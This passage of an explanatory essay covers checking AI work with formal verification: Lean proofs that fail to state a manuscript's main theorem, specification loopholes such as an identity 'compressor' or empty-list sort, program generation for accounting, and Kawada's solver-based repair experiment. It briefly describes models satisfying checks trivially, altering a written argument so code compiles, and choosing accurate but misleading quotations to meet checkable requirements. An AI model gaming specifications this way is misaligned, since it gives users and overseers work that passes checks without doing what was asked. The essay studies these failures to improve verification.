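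However, the Lean code released with a manuscript does not always prove its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the manuscript. OpenAI had not claimed that every main result was formally proved. Its repository puts the share with a formal proof at about 42%, and the company describes the manuscripts as raw research data, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

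### Which statement the proof proves

Xena lists four questions to ask about any machine-checked proof: whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The first question needs a human reader. Software can do most of the checking for the other three, although compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

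Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. A careless author might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This statement looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Here people would notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds without revealing the mistake. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, but also notes that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof.

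How much work it takes to check a theorem's statement depends on the definitions behind it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used a one-line definition that was already in mathlib, Lean's main library, where human experts had reviewed it. By contrast, the company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it, since most mistakes in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

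A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding any Lean proof of a theorem and faithfully translating a written argument. An AI that has to produce code that compiles may change the argument. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match its paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore safe, but the argument in the paper remains unchecked.

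Announcements add one more translation, from the formal statement back into ordinary language. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. After the Lean code came out, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the code establishes existence only in a weak sense, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless other properties are established too. The objection concerns what people may conclude from the proof, not whether the proof is correct.

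### Letting the model write a program

Most everyday work doesn't need a theorem, but a model can still produce something that others can check, such as a program. An October 2026 article in Observer gives an example from accounting. A company may need to categorize the same kind of Uber payment 500 times, and usually only one category is right. If a model classified each payment separately with 99.9% accuracy and independent errors, it would have only a 61% chance of getting all 500 right.

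The writer's company, Campfire, increasingly has the language model write a SQL or Python program that applies fixed rules to the payments. The model may write a different program each time, but the company needs to ask for only one. That program then gives the same categories for the same payments, and accountants can read, test and rerun it during an audit. Campfire sells this kind of accounting software, and the article gives no measurements of how much accuracy improved. Evidence from outside Campfire also supports the approach, since models that couldn't list the moves for a large Towers of Hanoi puzzle could write a program that does.

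Generating a program replaces 500 separate chances of error with one. A wrong rule repeats the same error on every payment it affects, as in the Vancouver index, but this makes it much easier to find. If the program puts every payment containing the word "Uber" under travel, it will misclassify every meal from Uber Eats, and a single test with one of those meals will reveal the fault. If a model classifies each payment afresh, a test might miss its occasional errors.

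This works only when someone can write down the rule. A payment with a vague description may still need a model or a person to interpret it, and that judgement is no more repeatable than before. The program can at least send such payments to a separate list.

### Programs that come with proofs

Testing a generated program covers only some inputs. A model can also write a proof that the program meets a specification on all inputs, and a checker such as Lean can verify the proof. In a March talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator described a general-purpose AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI, which had no special training in proving theorems, then proved the code correct for every possible input. In April, de Moura presented a more ambitious project to verify the protocol of the messaging service Signal and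 the code that implements it.

Researchers have also built a large benchmark for this kind of work, which they call vericoding to distinguish it from "vibe coding", where the model works from a loose description in ordinary language. According to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, the benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications, 7,141 in Lean and the rest in Dafny and Verus, two languages designed for verified programming. The model receives a specification and has to write both the program and whatever the checker needs to confirm it. Someone still has to supply the specification, which can be wrong in several ways.

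The most common danger is probably leaving something out. An obvious requirement for a compression program is

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x. A program that returns every file unchanged satisfies this perfectly, just as a model that skipped both edits would have scored 100% on the document round trips. The specification must also say something about the size or format of the compressed file. Likewise, a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order.

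Numbers in a specification may also behave differently from what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 20 − 50 = 0. If a ledger's specification stores the balance as a natural number, a model can easily prove that the account is never overdrawn. The proof is valid but worthless, because withdrawing 50 dollars from an account that holds 20 leaves a balance of zero instead of a 30-dollar debt. If 30 dollars are then deposited, the ledger shows 30 instead of 0.

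A third mistake is to assume something impossible. A theorem about every ledger whose entries are all positive and add up to less than zero is true whatever it concludes, since no such ledger exists. The contradiction is rarely this obvious, but a long list of assumptions can contain one that nobody notices. One safeguard is to find an example that satisfies all the assumptions. Another is to check that the specification rejects deliberately wrong programs.

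If the same model writes both the specification and the program, it may misread the request the same way both times. The proof will then show that the program meets the specification, even though neither matches the request.

### External checkers and self-checking

A model can also check its own work. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it just gave them. Large gains required a sound external checker, and the amount of detail in the criticism made little difference. Newer models may well be better at finding their own mistakes. But a model that checks itself can make the same error in the check as in its first answer, which a separate program is much less likely to do.

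Kawada tested external checking on 816 problems about schedules, seating plans and logic puzzles. Over four to ten turns, the user adds requirements, such as "Bob can't come on Tuesday", and after each turn the model must give an answer that meets all of them so far. The system records the requirements in a formal ledger, and a program called a solver checks that the ledger has no contradictions and that the answer obeys it. If either check fails, the model gets a description of the error and up to two more attempts. For a contradiction, the description includes a smallest set of requirements that can't all hold, such as Ann before Bob, Bob before Cara and Cara before Ann.

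| Model | Correct turns, best method without repair | Correct turns, with repair | Remaining errors where the answer broke a consistent ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Repair improved every model by 1.8 to 15 percentage points. In nearly all the remaining errors, the ledger was consistent but the answer broke one of its requirements. Kawada calls this mismatch between an answer and the ledger "drift". A system that checked only whether its ledger was consistent would have missed nearly all of these errors.

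Every problem has a solution at every turn, so a contradiction can appear only if the system misreads a requirement when adding it to the ledger. The small number of contradictions is therefore weak evidence about the models. Kawada also warns that repair may raise overall accuracy while leaving drift unchanged or making it worse. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because the methods without repair produced no comparable logs.

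Repair worked much better on some faults than on others. Qwen3-8B's next attempt was right 65.5% of the time when it had left someone out of an answer, but only 4% of the time when its answer had broken the ledger. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate after a broken ledger was 33.3%. One likely reason is that the feedback didn't identify which requirement the answer had broken, and Kawada suggests adding this. Accuracy also fell steeply as requirements accumulated. Even with repair, gpt-oss-120b went from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth.

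These results mostly concern the model's ability to use the feedback, so they are less discouraging for external checking than they look. The solver had detected the bad answers, so the system could have withheld them. It could also have used the solver to find a valid schedule and the model only to read the requirements, much like the use of an external register for the room swaps. Either way, the result depends on the ledger being right. If the model wrongly records that Bob can't come on Thursday, the solver will enforce that rule without detecting the error.

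### Tasks without a checkable specification

For many of the tasks people give language models, nobody can write a specification that a program could check. No program can establish that a summary is fair, that medical advice suits the patient, that a contract serves the client's interests, or that a reply to an angry customer has the right tone. People can check forecasts and business plans only after the event, if at all.

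Parts of such tasks may still have exact requirements. Software can confirm that every quotation in a summary occurs in the source, or that an edit to a contract left the other clauses unchanged, but not that the quotations represent the source fairly or that the new clause is wise. A model that learns to satisfy the checkable part may even do worse on the rest, for instance by choosing accurate but misleading quotations.

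The same is true of mathematics, where an unusually large part can be checked exactly. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that it is interesting or that anyone can learn from the proof. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of the Monash mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem.
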